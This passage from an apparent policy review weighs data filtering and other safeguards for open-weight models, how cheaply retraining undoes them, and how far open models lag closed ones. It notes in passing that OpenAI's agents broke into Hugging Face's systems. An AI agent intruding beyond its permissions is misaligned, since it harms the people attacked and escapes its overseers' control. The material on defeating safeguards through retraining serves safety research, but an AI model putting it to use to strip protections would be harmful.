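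But 300 million tokens is only about one for every 1,800 in the model's original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that the computing was cheap but argued that the data would be the obstacle. The material behind their test had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That is plausible, but it means the safeguard depends on how well access to the data is controlled.

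Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant paper's abstract, it answered questions about the paper well. An unlearning method called circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining and supplied text together. The researchers note that a person who can find the text could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring if the model is much better than the person at working out how to use it.

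Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. In earlier studies, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any data, while specialized facts appear in few documents.

### Successors in 2026

Filtering whole documents out of training data discards a lot of harmless text to remove a few bad sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models can't do much that is dangerous. Filtering tokens damaged biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

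The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, so knowing less about medicine did not stop them from recognizing those questions.

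In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the discarded medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on this text, which made the model worse at predicting it. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. A billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens, 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the ratio was only 3.

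The 20-fold improvement is from a very low base, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the model's training data. On medical exam questions, the method's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack. The token counts can't be compared directly with those in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a much smaller model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer specialists' questions.

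Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, found that filtering training data was a less durable safeguard in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left other tasks almost unaffected. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The sequences were already public, so obtaining them was not the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues had counted on.

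The cost of recovery rose with model size. If it kept rising in proportion, undoing the filter in a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. That size is far outside the range anyone has tested, but the estimate suggests that size alone would stop an amateur but not a well-funded group. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that society may also have to control access to the models or to the data.

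It is even less clear that filtering could work for cybersecurity, the subject of most of 2026's disputes over safeguards. Defenders and attackers need the same knowledge of software flaws, and a model that had never seen such flaws would probably be a poor programmer. Casper and colleagues list filtering for cybersecurity as an open question. They also cite a test in which filtering did little for gpt-oss, though developers publish too few details about their filters for anyone to explain why filtering works in one model and fails in another. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends combining filtering with other defenses, though it calls filtering one of the most durable available.

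A developer could also concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training and delete that part before publication. The developer would keep the complete version for vetted users, as in a trusted access scheme. It is unknown whether determined retraining could restore the deleted knowledge in a very large model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, a safeguard on a closed model no longer limits what attackers can get. They can switch to the open-weight model, much as drivers with interlocks can take another car. A condition on closed models can therefore be effective only as long as open-weight models lag behind them.

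Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on December 3, 2026, using an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind and matched the original Fable 5. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so it was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Anyone could then download a model that outscored Fable 5, 148 days after Fable 5's release.

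The estimated lag is longer for cybersecurity. In the summer, UK AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. According to *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, it was 6 to 7 months in October.

| Date | What was compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
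| July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity index (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General ability (Raschka) | 3 months |

These differences come partly from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models.

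Safeguards on closed models can matter during the lag. The US government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out in June, was weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's original fallback. An attacker who wanted more than Opus 4.8 could provide therefore had to get past Fable 5's safeguards or wait. UK AISI calls the lag preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems. After the lag, the attacker's tools may also be cheaper. A long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and would cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

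### Should publication depend on lasting safeguards?

Some argue that developers should publish a dangerous model only if they can show that its safeguards will last, because publication can't be reversed. A company can repair an imperfect safeguard on a closed model after release, as Anthropic did, but an open-weight model has to withstand every attack invented later. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that some models might enable serious misuse even if published with safeguards. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

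Supporters of open weights reply that such a rule would sacrifice large benefits. Users can run open models on their own computers without sending data to anyone, and no company can withdraw or change those models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Outside researchers can also study the weights directly, which allows safety research that closed models do not. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, stresses the value of open models for defense. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

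*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes an open letter, signed in July by those three companies and others, which argued that such restrictions would weaken competition and drive users to Chinese models. The signatories have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the problem they describe is real. An American rule would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an attacker has little reason to prefer Ergo to a stronger model.

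This leads to the argument that regulators should judge a release by what it adds to the models already available. That is the right test for a single release, and it is how Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June. It would allow most open-weight models, because most are less capable than one that is already public, but it would not justify releasing the first open-weight model to reach a new level of danger. The comparison must include only models that an attacker can get, so a closed model with working safeguards should not count as already available.

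The US government's voluntary framework for testing new models before release has so far exempted open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that they might face review later if their abilities jump. The exemption makes sense while open-weight models are well behind closed ones. But review before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them, and a jump in ability may become apparent only after publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once developers have lost control of the weights, export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

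A workable condition would require testers to retrain the model with a stated budget and realistic data, and compare its dangerous abilities with those of the best open-weight model already public. Developers could publish any model that added little. Whether they could publish the rest would depend almost entirely on how large a retraining budget the safeguards had to withstand. The models in *Deep Ignorance* would apparently fail if the threshold were $100 of retraining by someone with good data. A strict standard would therefore currently amount to a ban on publishing the most dangerous models, which some advocates of the condition would accept.

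Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer gives partial access first and publishes the weights later. This would let the developer find unexpected uses while it could still change the model, and give defenders more time. It would delay the benefits of openness by a few months, which is much less harmful than losing them, but the safeguards would last no longer once the weights were published.
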